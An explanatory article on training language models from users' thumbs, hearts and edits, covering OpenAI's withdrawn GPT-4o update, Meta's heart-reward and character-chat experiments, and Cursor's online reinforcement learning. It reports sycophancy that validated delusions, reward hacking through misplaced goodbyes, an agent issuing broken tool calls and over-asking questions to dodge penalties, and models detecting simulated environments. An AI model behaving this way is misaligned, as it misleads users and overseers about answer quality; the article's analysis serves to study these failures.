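# Training language models on feedback from their users: the risks, and what a safer method would need

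## What is in-the-wild user feedback, and how does it train a model?

A large language model produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities that depend on the text so far. Developers build one in two stages. In pre-training, they fit the model to an enormous body of text so that it can continue documents. In post-training, they turn it into an assistant using worked examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, a procedure that makes highly scored behaviour more likely. In the standard method, the scores come from annotators, who are paid to judge model answers under written guidelines.

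In-the-wild user feedback comes from people using a finished product for their own purposes. They click thumbs up or thumbs down, rephrase a question after a bad answer, or keep or delete a suggested line of code. A company can use these signals to see how well its product is working. It can also train the model on them, so that the next version does more of whatever users rewarded.

### From a click to a changed model

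Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to word a difficult email to a landlord, likes the answer and taps the thumbs-up. The product logs the conversation, the answer and the thumbs-up. Software turns the log into a labelled example with a context $x$, an answer $y$ and a label $c = 1$ for approval. Some systems count only one kind of reaction and give every other answer $c = 0$, so an answer that annoyed the user gets the same label as one the user read and used without reacting.

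Reinforcement learning generates a great many fresh answers that no user has rated. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would judge an answer, and its score stands in for the missing judgement. The usual recipe needs comparisons. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, showed annotators between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. Each ranking breaks up into pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952, links such choices to scores:

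$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ in context $x$, $\phi$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts $\phi$ to minimise the loss

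$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $D$ of comparisons. If the annotator did prefer the answer with the two-point lead, the loss on that pair is 0.13. If the annotator preferred the other one, it is 2.13, and training moves the scores accordingly.

The thumbs-up from the landlord email does not fit this formula, because there is no second answer to subtract. One way round the problem is a classifier that predicts whether a reaction will occur. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained one at Meta to predict whether a user would leave a heart on a chatbot's message. With $s_\phi(x,y)$ for the classifier's raw score, the predicted probability and the loss (binary cross-entropy) are

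$$P_\phi(x,y) = \sigma(s_\phi(x,y)), \qquad L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[c\log P_\phi(x,y) + (1-c)\log(1-P_\phi(x,y))\big]$$

When an answer has a heart, only the first term counts and the loss shrinks as the prediction approaches 1; otherwise, only the second term counts and the loss shrinks as the prediction approaches 0. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so a classifier that always predicted "no heart" would be right about 99.9% of the time but useless. Han and colleagues raised the share of hearts in the training data to 10%, so the output is a score for comparing answers rather than the literal chance of a heart in live use.

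Now the assistant itself changes. The model in training, which researchers call the policy and write $\pi_\theta$, answers a batch of prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to raise the following quantity, here in the notation of Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

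The first part is the average reward of the policy's own answers. The second part is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before this stage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the new model's answers, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that the new model is ten times as likely to give as the old one contributes $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ to that average, which at $\beta = 0.1$ is a penalty of 0.23 points of reward. Without the penalty, the policy can drift into text that reads badly but still gets a high reward, since the reward model only approximates a person's judgment.

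A classifier of user reactions can replace $r_\phi$ or, more cautiously, be used alongside it as one of several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the second approach for ChatGPT, with reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

The training run ends with a new checkpoint, a saved version of the model. The company tests it and, if satisfied, releases it to all users, including the tenant with the landlord. The next round of training uses their reactions to the new version.

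### Thumbs without pairs

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are unpaired data, because each label belongs to one answer in one conversation and nobody has rated an alternative answer at the same point. Pairs have the advantage of holding the prompt fixed, so any difference in judgement must come from the answers. A single thumbs-up at the end of a long chat may reflect the last answer, an earlier one, or the user's own question. Han and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost without pairs in a small experiment. They took an open dataset of annotators' comparisons, randomly discarded one answer from each pair and trained a classifier on what was left. It was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than a reward model trained on the intact pairs. That is encouraging, but the annotators had seen both answers before judging, whereas users rating a live chat have no second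 answer to compare.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), the method of Ethayarajh and colleagues, does without a separate reward model. It takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses against a reference point and feel losses more sharply. KTO starts from an implied reward, which measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began, and a reference point $z_0$, which measures how far the policy has moved overall:

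$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}, \qquad z_0 = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y'|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'|x)\big)$$

The $y'$ ranges over all possible answers. The value of a labelled example is then

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{after a thumbs-up}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{after a thumbs-down}\end{cases}$$

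and training minimises $\mathbb{E}[\lambda_y - v(x,y)]$, where $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ applies. In this formula $\beta$ controls how quickly the value levels off. A thumbs-up pushes the likelihood of that answer up and a thumbs-down pushes it down, in both cases relative to $z_0$. The subtraction matters. If the policy raises the likelihood of approved answers in some blunt way that shifts everything else too, $z_0$ rises as well and the gain disappears.

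The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for an imbalance between approved and disapproved examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping $\lambda_D n_D / \lambda_U n_U$ between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of approved and disapproved examples. With one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-down, that means $\lambda_U = 1$ and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. On models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat Direct Preference Optimization, a popular method that needs pairs. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it still beat that method after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the approved examples. Because $\sigma$ is flat at both ends, an example far out of line with the current policy barely changes it. This limits the damage from a mistaken click, but it also means KTO ignores some examples that are correct but hard to learn. The researchers tested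 KTO on public preference datasets that they had split into separate examples, so the results don't show how well it works with thumbs from a live product. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, run KTO in a loop of deployment and retraining with simulated users.

### Explicit and implicit signals

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user chooses to give, such as a thumbs-up or a heart. Implicit feedback is a judgement the company infers from the user's behaviour. Usage varies a little. Han and colleagues, for example, call hearts implicit, although the user has to long-press a message and pick the emoji.

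Much implicit feedback comes from what users type after a model's reply. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of chatbot logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They sorted users' replies into praise and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for something the answer left out. Praise was rare, but feedback of some kind made up more than half of users' messages later in long conversations. A language model asked to label every turn of a conversation found only about 36% of the turns that human readers had marked as feedback.

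Other implicit signals can be collected without reading what users write. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports how often programmers accept suggestions from its Copilot assistant and how many of the accepted characters they keep. The Tab feature in the code editor Cursor proposes the programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes turning the programmer's response directly into a reward, so no reward model is needed. In its simplified example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$, so a policy that maximises this reward shows a suggestion only when $p$ exceeds 25%.

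### Users and annotators

Annotators are a small, selected group. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after a screening test, gave them detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Two of these contractors still agreed on a comparison only about 73% of the time. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had also found it hard to get agreement, even from labelers who understood the task alike and were trying to be consistent. Nobody screens or instructs users. Those who give feedback are a small, self-selected share of all users, and some of them do so in bad faith.

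Users understand their own questions better than annotators do, but they often have less information for judging the answer. An annotator has to guess what a stranger meant by a prompt, a problem that Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge. The user knows what the prompt meant and may soon find out whether the advice worked. However, the user usually sees only one answer, with nothing to compare it to, and may not see what the model did in the background. Williams and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant whose booking tool fails without the user seeing it.

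Annotators and users also want different things. An annotator's job is to apply the guidelines, so a company can change what annotators reward by rewriting the guidelines. Ouyang and colleagues did this within a single project, telling contractors to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when judging the final models. Users might want an email written, companionship or a joke, and a company can't change what they reward by giving them new instructions.

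When users rate answers to their own prompts, a long conversation may reveal the rater's age, mood and politics, and some products also keep a memory of earlier chats. In the InstructGPT setup, by contrast, the prompt reveals nothing about the annotator who will rate the answer. Training on user feedback can therefore produce a model that answers different kinds of raters differently. Both personalisation and the targeted manipulation that Williams and colleagues set out to study depend on this.

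### Measuring, training and the speed of the loop

Feedback can also be used only to measure a model. The standard tool is the A/B test, an experiment that randomly gives different users different versions of a product and compares what they do. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in behaviour points to the version rather than the users. OpenAI runs small A/B tests on candidate models after its safety checks and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Han and colleagues use their classifier both to forecast how a finished model will fare with users and to provide a reward in training.

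Training on user feedback optimises for the score more strongly than A/B testing does. An A/B test picks among a handful of finished candidates, while a training run makes thousands of small adjustments, each in whatever direction raises the score. Training is therefore far more likely to produce a model that raises the score in odd ways. Still, a company that always releases the candidate with the most thumbs-up is also optimising for thumbs-up, but slowly.

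Speed varies as much as use. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in the year after its launch in May 2024, each with new post-training. Cursor's loop is close to continuous: a round of deployment and data collection for Tab took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025. The reason for the hurry lies in the policy gradient theorem, the rule by which Tab learns:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\, R(s,a)\big]$$

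$J$ is the average reward, $s$ the state of the user's code, $a$ the suggestion and $R$ the reward it received. The left side is the direction in which to move the parameters, and the right side is an average that engineers can estimate from logs. The equation holds only if the data are on-policy, meaning that the suggestions come from the policy being updated. After one update, the existing logs come from an older version of the model. A reward model can score the new model's answers without involving users, which is why collecting feedback in slow batches works for chatbots. When users provide the rewards directly, engineers have to deploy the updated model to get new on-policy data.

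### The case for learning from users

The obvious argument for training on user feedback is cost. Developers have to hire, train and pay annotators, while users give thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for free. User feedback can also be plentiful, since Tab alone handles over 400 million requests a day. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO betting that this volume could make up for a weaker signal.

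The data also come from real work. Ouyang and colleagues found that open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of what OpenAI's customers used the models for. Classification and question answering, which public research datasets favour because they are easy to mark, made up about 18%. Developers could simulate users instead, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, who retrain Cursor's coding agent as often as every five hours, argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

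Annotators may also have the wrong priorities. Han and colleagues object that annotation optimises for preferences that researchers define, when the people who matter are the model's users. Ouyang and colleagues had already acknowledged that their procedure fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own contractors and researchers.

There is also recent evidence that users know things the model does not. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise answers that users had complained about, with and without seeing the complaint. Seeing it raised the share of problems resolved from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. In cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, a strong language model acting as judge preferred that revision just 34%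 of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. If automated judges miss real corrections this often, earlier studies that relied on them may have underestimated the value of user feedback.

There are reasons to discount this result somewhat. On these real conversations, the automated check for whether a problem was resolved agreed only weakly with human readers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was strong (0.81) in a companion experiment with planted errors, where feedback also helped. The researchers had also filtered out complaints that would not apply to everyone asking the same question, such as a request that a pasta recipe be vegan, which left only 47.9% of them. Revising one answer after seeing the complaint is also easier than training a model to avoid the fault next time. When Liu and colleagues trained on answers rewritten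 using users' complaints, performance improved on a test of short questions but not on one of longer, more complex requests.

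## What happened when companies trained on it?

OpenAI, Meta and Cursor have all described training on their users' reactions, OpenAI for ChatGPT, Meta for two chat systems and Cursor for its coding tools. In each case, the metric the company wanted to raise mostly went up. Each company also got behaviour it had not wanted, from misplaced goodbyes to flattery so bad that OpenAI withdrew the model.

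These accounts come from the companies, which chose what to measure and what to publish, and no outsider can repeat an A/B test on Instagram. Journalists have also reported on the ChatGPT case, and their reporting does not entirely agree with OpenAI's account.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users or flattered them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it endorsing harmful and delusional statements. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit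 the damage, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. On May 2 it gave more detail. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier chats and fresher data. One change added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

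OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment, and said that each change had looked beneficial individually and "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that memory did so broadly. OpenAI's published account does not compare the full update with the same update without the thumbs signal. The thumbs signal is therefore a plausible cause, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the change it explains.

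### How a useful signal can tip the balance

A small calculation shows how several harmless changes could add up to a harmful one. All the scores here are invented. Suppose the total reward for an answer $y$ is

$$R(y) = r_{\text{primary}}(y) + w\, r_{\text{user}}(y)$$

where $w$ is the weight on the user signal. A user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid answer gets 0.8 from the primary reward and 0.5 from the user reward, because criticism is less welcome. A flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. The totals are $0.8 + 0.5w$ and $0.6 + 0.9w$, so flattery wins once $0.4w$ exceeds 0.2, which happens when $w$ passes 0.5. At $w = 0.4$ the candid answer leads by 1.00 to 0.96. At $w = 0.6$ it trails by 1.10 to 1.14.

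The tipping point is the candid answer's lead on the primary reward divided by the flattering answer's lead on the user reward, so anything that shrinks the first lead lowers the tipping point. Suppose the company sets $w$ at 0.4, which is safe, but another change in the same update raises the primary reward for flattery from 0.6 to 0.65. The tipping point falls to 0.375, and flattery now wins by 1.01 to 1.00. A team that tested the two changes separately would have seen the candid answer win both times.

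Even a lead of 0.01 can become a strong tendency over the thousands of small adjustments in a training run.

### Why the tests passed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which it runs before any user sees a model, generally looked good. None of the evaluations it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, although it was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

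The A/B tests were unlikely to catch the problem because their measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had just added to the training. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will flatter more, and a test that counts them will show an improvement. An A/B test can show that the training worked on live users, but not whether those users were right to approve.

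The remaining check was OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time with each new model before launch. Some of them said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they worried more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the positive numbers over these impressions and released the model. It later called that the wrong decision and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

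The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* relays a more critical account from the New York Times. A version of the update labelled "HH" internally became the favourite in A/B tests because users came back more often. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for the model's tone, tried it, found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. In both accounts, staff voiced doubts but OpenAI gave more weight to the metrics. The accounts differ on whether OpenAI missed the sycophancy or knew about it and overruled the people who had found it. If it knew, the failure was more one of management than of measurement.

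### OpenAI's use of user signals before and after

The thumbs signal was new in April 2025, but OpenAI had been training on users' choices for longer. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported this in the Wall Street Journal in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. People involved in the training told the reporters that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and that OpenAI turned their choices into a training signal. OpenAI called the method LUPO internally, for "local user preference optimization".

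Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on these signals did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning. OpenAI then entered one anonymously on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and it did far better than expected. Users may value things that science questions don't measure, such as a clear and friendly reply to an ordinary email. Or the training may have taught the model to win comparisons without giving better answers. Both explanations may be true, and these two results aren't enough to tell. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

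OpenAI kept training on user feedback after the incident, but told the reporters that it had adjusted its training to stop the feedback from becoming too powerful. GPT-5, released in August 2025, uses a router to send each question to one of several models. According to *Introducing GPT‑5*, OpenAI continuously trains this router on signals that include when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. Training a router this way leaves less room for flattery than training a model that writes the answers, and the correctness signal means the router doesn't learn from approval alone.

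In early December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote a memo asking for "better use of user signals" in ChatGPT and gave the top spot on LM Arena as an example of the goal. Schechner and colleagues report that he thought the company had dealt with the worst of the problem and could now get the benefits. One person who had worked on the model described its effect on daily active users as a "wow" bump. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that the company balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing.

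Many users also wanted an effusive model. They complained about the colder tone of GPT-5, which was less effusive than GPT-4o, and Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Meanwhile, families of users who had killed themselves or become delusional were suing OpenAI over GPT-4o. Those cases concern long use of the model, not only the few days of the April update, and OpenAI and others consider it unsettled how far chatbots cause such episodes.

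### Hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues ran the comparison that is missing from OpenAI's account. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on a reward that predicted heart reactions, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three versions also used a helpfulness reward learned from annotators, with a weight of 0.7, and a safety reward with a weight of 0.3. During training, each version wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the best-scoring one.

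They chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts correlated more strongly with users staying active. Among new users, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of messages that got a heart on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are correlations, and people who already like a product may simply give more hearts.

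They then assigned live users at random to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
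| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The headline gains are large in relative terms but tiny in absolute terms. Hearts appear on about 0.1% of messages, so a 28% rise means roughly 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The smaller gain is also much less certain than the 28% rise. Its published confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 18.7%, and even that is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent. Meta randomised by user, and one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts.

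Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% at the smaller weight and 16% at the larger. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between scores are meaningful in the Bradley–Terry model. If the published averages are on that model's scale, the larger drop of 0.25 points means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, a noticeable but not severe loss. Safety violations rose by 1.4 percentage points at the smaller weight and no further at the larger. Han and colleagues somewhat overstate these results when they describe their models as gaining hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

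Part of the safety problem was that users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one, so the classifier that predicted hearts sometimes gave proper refusals low scores. The researchers tried filtering such examples out of the classifier's training data, but this helped only marginally, and they relied on the safety reward to address the problem.

The goodbyes are the clearest case of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what it was meant to measure. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation they have enjoyed, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The heart was presumably for the whole conversation, but the classifier could only attach it to the last message. The chat model, trained to score well on the classifier, began to overuse phrases like "bye, sending love!".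 At the larger weight, it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Irritated users didn't correct this because a reply that annoyed them was labeled the same as any other reply without a heart. The model was therefore barely penalized for a misplaced goodbye, while a well-timed one doubled its chance of a heart.

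According to Han and colleagues, visible reward hacking appeared at the larger weight but not at the smaller. But "bye" was already nearly three times as common at the smaller weight. In their examples comparing that version with the baseline, one reply to a user's greeting says it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day. It seems safer to say that the hacking grew with the weight and became obvious at 0.3.

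The classifier predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier models not trained for hearts, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta then saw in live tests. However, it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. The heart-trained models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues concluded that the signal was probably useful only for tone and style.

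### Engagement as the goal

Engagement was itself the goal for Meta's other chat system. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model that plays AI characters, which users create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested seven generations before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more between August 2024 and April 2025.

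They measured engagement in two ways. For breadth, they divided a seven-day test into periods and recorded whether user $i$ engaged in each period $d$ ($Y_{i,d} = 1$) or not ($Y_{i,d} = 0$). Breadth is the average of these values over all users in the group. For depth, they took each user's total engagement $S_i$, in a unit they leave unspecified, and averaged it over the users who engaged at all:

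$$\text{breadth} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{d\in\mathcal{D}} Y_{i,d}\Big], \qquad \text{depth} = \mathbb{E}\big[S_i \mid S_i > 0\big]$$

Depth alone would be misleading, because a version that drove casual users away would raise it by leaving only enthusiasts in the average. Breadth would fall in that case. Neither measure distinguishes a user who enjoys the chats from one who can't stop.

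Seven of the eight public releases beat the version they replaced. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. Some of the improvement across releases came from image features rather than from learning what people like. Image generation, a new feature, added 1.7% to breadth in version 9, and letting the model decide when to send a picture was the main cause of a further 2.1% gain in version 10.

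This project gave users' reactions little direct influence over the model. The team built classifiers to predict five reactions: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. They concluded that such classifiers were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning because the model would exploit their biases. Users tended to ignore a useful clarifying question and give the thumbs-up to the final answer, so the classifier scored long answers above clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery and pleasantries are common. Nie and colleagues connect this pattern to the sycophancy in ChatGPT, and it also produced the goodbyes.

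The remaining biases are less obvious. The ratio of positive to negative labels varied widely between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier could predict the labels well by recognising the activity without judging the reply. Classifiers also gave too much weight to the user's satisfaction with earlier messages.

The main reward therefore came from annotators, whose judgements the team could control and filter. Two of the user signals, continuing and thumbs-up, had a minor role in rejection sampling, in which models write several answers to a prompt and developers train on the best one. Relying on annotators makes the reward less noisy, but the goal is still engagement, because the annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were. If it is unhealthy for a chatbot to be as engaging as possible, careful annotation does not solve the problem.

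### The release that failed

The release that failed was version 12, the fifth after the launch. Breadth barely moved (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. There had been a warning in a check the team ran before each release, which measured how often the reward model preferred the new version's answers to the old version's. For successful releases, the figure was usually between 50% and 65%. For version 12, it was 70.7% on user traffic, where the reward model had learned its preferences, but only 43.7% on internal traffic, where it preferred the old version's answers more often.

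Nie and colleagues call this overfitting. A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from. With enough training against it, the chat model learns to give answers that score well because the reward model overrates them. Careful annotation does not prevent this, because the reward model that failed was trained mainly on annotators' preferences. The team now aims for a figure of about 60%, treats 65% as the limit, and takes a wide gap between the two kinds of traffic as a warning sign. The later releases kept to this and did well, but the limit is only a rule of thumb because it is based on one failure in eight.

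Meta noticed the fault in version 12 because engagement fell. A fault that users found engaging would have been harder to spot, and emoji use hints at this. It rose sharply in versions 11 and 12, until the team judged it excessive and changed the annotation guidelines and the data. Yet version 11 had one of the best engagement results in the series.

In one experiment, the team removed every emoji from the reward model's input so that it could not reward them, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chat model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversations it trained on. When those conversations come from a deployed product, the old model wrote half the messages, and its habits can pass to the next version even if they are never rewarded.

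Reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to late September 2024 correctly predicted annotators' preferences in three later batches of live chats only 50% to 51% of the time, which is about chance. After retraining, it was right 67% of the time on the newest batch. The chat model also benefited from recent data. Training it on prompts from the latest version's traffic gave 10.6% more depth than training on older prompts. So there is a technical reason to keep collecting data from users, even when annotators do the judging.

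Some other qualities improved and others got worse. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. On a test of difficult mathematics, version 7 scored 50.5%, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it started from. That loss came before the public launch, so it reflects tuning the model for social chat rather than learning from the public.

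### Cursor's fast loop

Cursor first applied its method to Tab, rewarding the model when programmers accepted its suggestions. The version that Jain and his co-authors described in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming the amount of coding was the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). The improvement was modest and plausible, and came almost entirely from leaving out suggestions that users didn't want.

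Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code on the user's behalf. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes Composer's basic training as continued pre-training followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. Most reinforcement learning for coding models takes place in simulated coding environments, but Jackson and colleagues add a loop that learns from real users. Each cycle gathers billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, and turns users' responses into rewards. Engineers then run the updated model through automated tests and release it if it has not become significantly worse. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

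In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to know how reliable the smaller figures are. Still, a kept edit is better evidence than a heart reaction to a farewell message, because a programmer who keeps an edit has usually had some reason to look at it.

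Composer also found two ways to game its reward. The first involved tool calls, the structured requests it issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded every example with a broken call, and Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. The arithmetic of training is enough to explain this, although Cursor describes the broken calls as deliberate. A real attempt that fails gets a negative reward and becomes less likely, while broken calls went unpenalized because they were left out of the training data. Since the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one, some of the probability that real attempts lose goes to broken calls. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

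Composer's other trick was to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask such questions when a request is ambiguous, but this reward did not penalise asking too many. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not changed the reward to stabilise it.

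Meta and Cursor both trained on rewards that did not measure whether a clarifying question was worth asking. Meta's thumbs classifier penalised these questions because users gave the thumbs-up to later answers, while Cursor's reward encouraged them because asking a question carried no risk.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live users gives a model more to exploit, because every step from collecting data to computing the reward can contain a loophole. But they argue that real users also make reward hacking harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. Users trying to finish their work are less forgiving, so each attempted hack in effect gives developers a bug report.

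This argument has some merit. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says that models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and then try tricks that work only in the simulation. A model can't do that when its training environment is the real product. But cheating in simulations is evidently easier to find than the argument suggests, since Cursor's *Composer 2.5* reports unexpected reward hacking in large-scale training on synthetic tasks.

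The argument also depends on a condition Jackson and colleagues state, that raising the reward leads to a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. This is true by definition, but it assumes away the problem. Both of Composer's tricks arose because the reward did not capture what users wanted. Cursor discovered the clarifying questions through monitoring, not user complaints. Each question may have looked sensible to the user who received it, and the pattern was visible only by counting edits across many conversations.

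How many faults users catch depends on what they can check and how soon. They can check nearly everything in a Tab suggestion, because it is a small change to code they are already working on. When they use Composer, they can see that a program crashes or a button doesn't work, but they are much less likely to notice a security hole or a bug that appears only with next month's data. Composer receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so an edit with a hidden fault can earn a reward long before anyone discovers the fault.

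Results are even harder to check with chatbots. Someone who asks whether a business plan is sound usually asks because they can't judge it themselves. When people use a chatbot for companionship, the only result to check may be how they feel, and a sycophantic model can make them feel better.

The GPT-4o update still offers some support for Cursor's view. The A/B test had favoured the model, but OpenAI became convinced that something was wrong after monitoring the full release for two days, including what users were saying about it. Users helped to expose the fault, but the ratings OpenAI had relied on for the launch had been favourable.

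Cursor expects its agents to work for longer in the background, with users coming back every few hours or less often. Jackson and colleagues think this will make feedback rarer but clearer, since users will judge a finished piece of work rather than a single edit. But users will also have seen less of how the work was done, and a longer piece of work has more places where they could miss a fault.

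## How well does a user's reaction measure a good answer?

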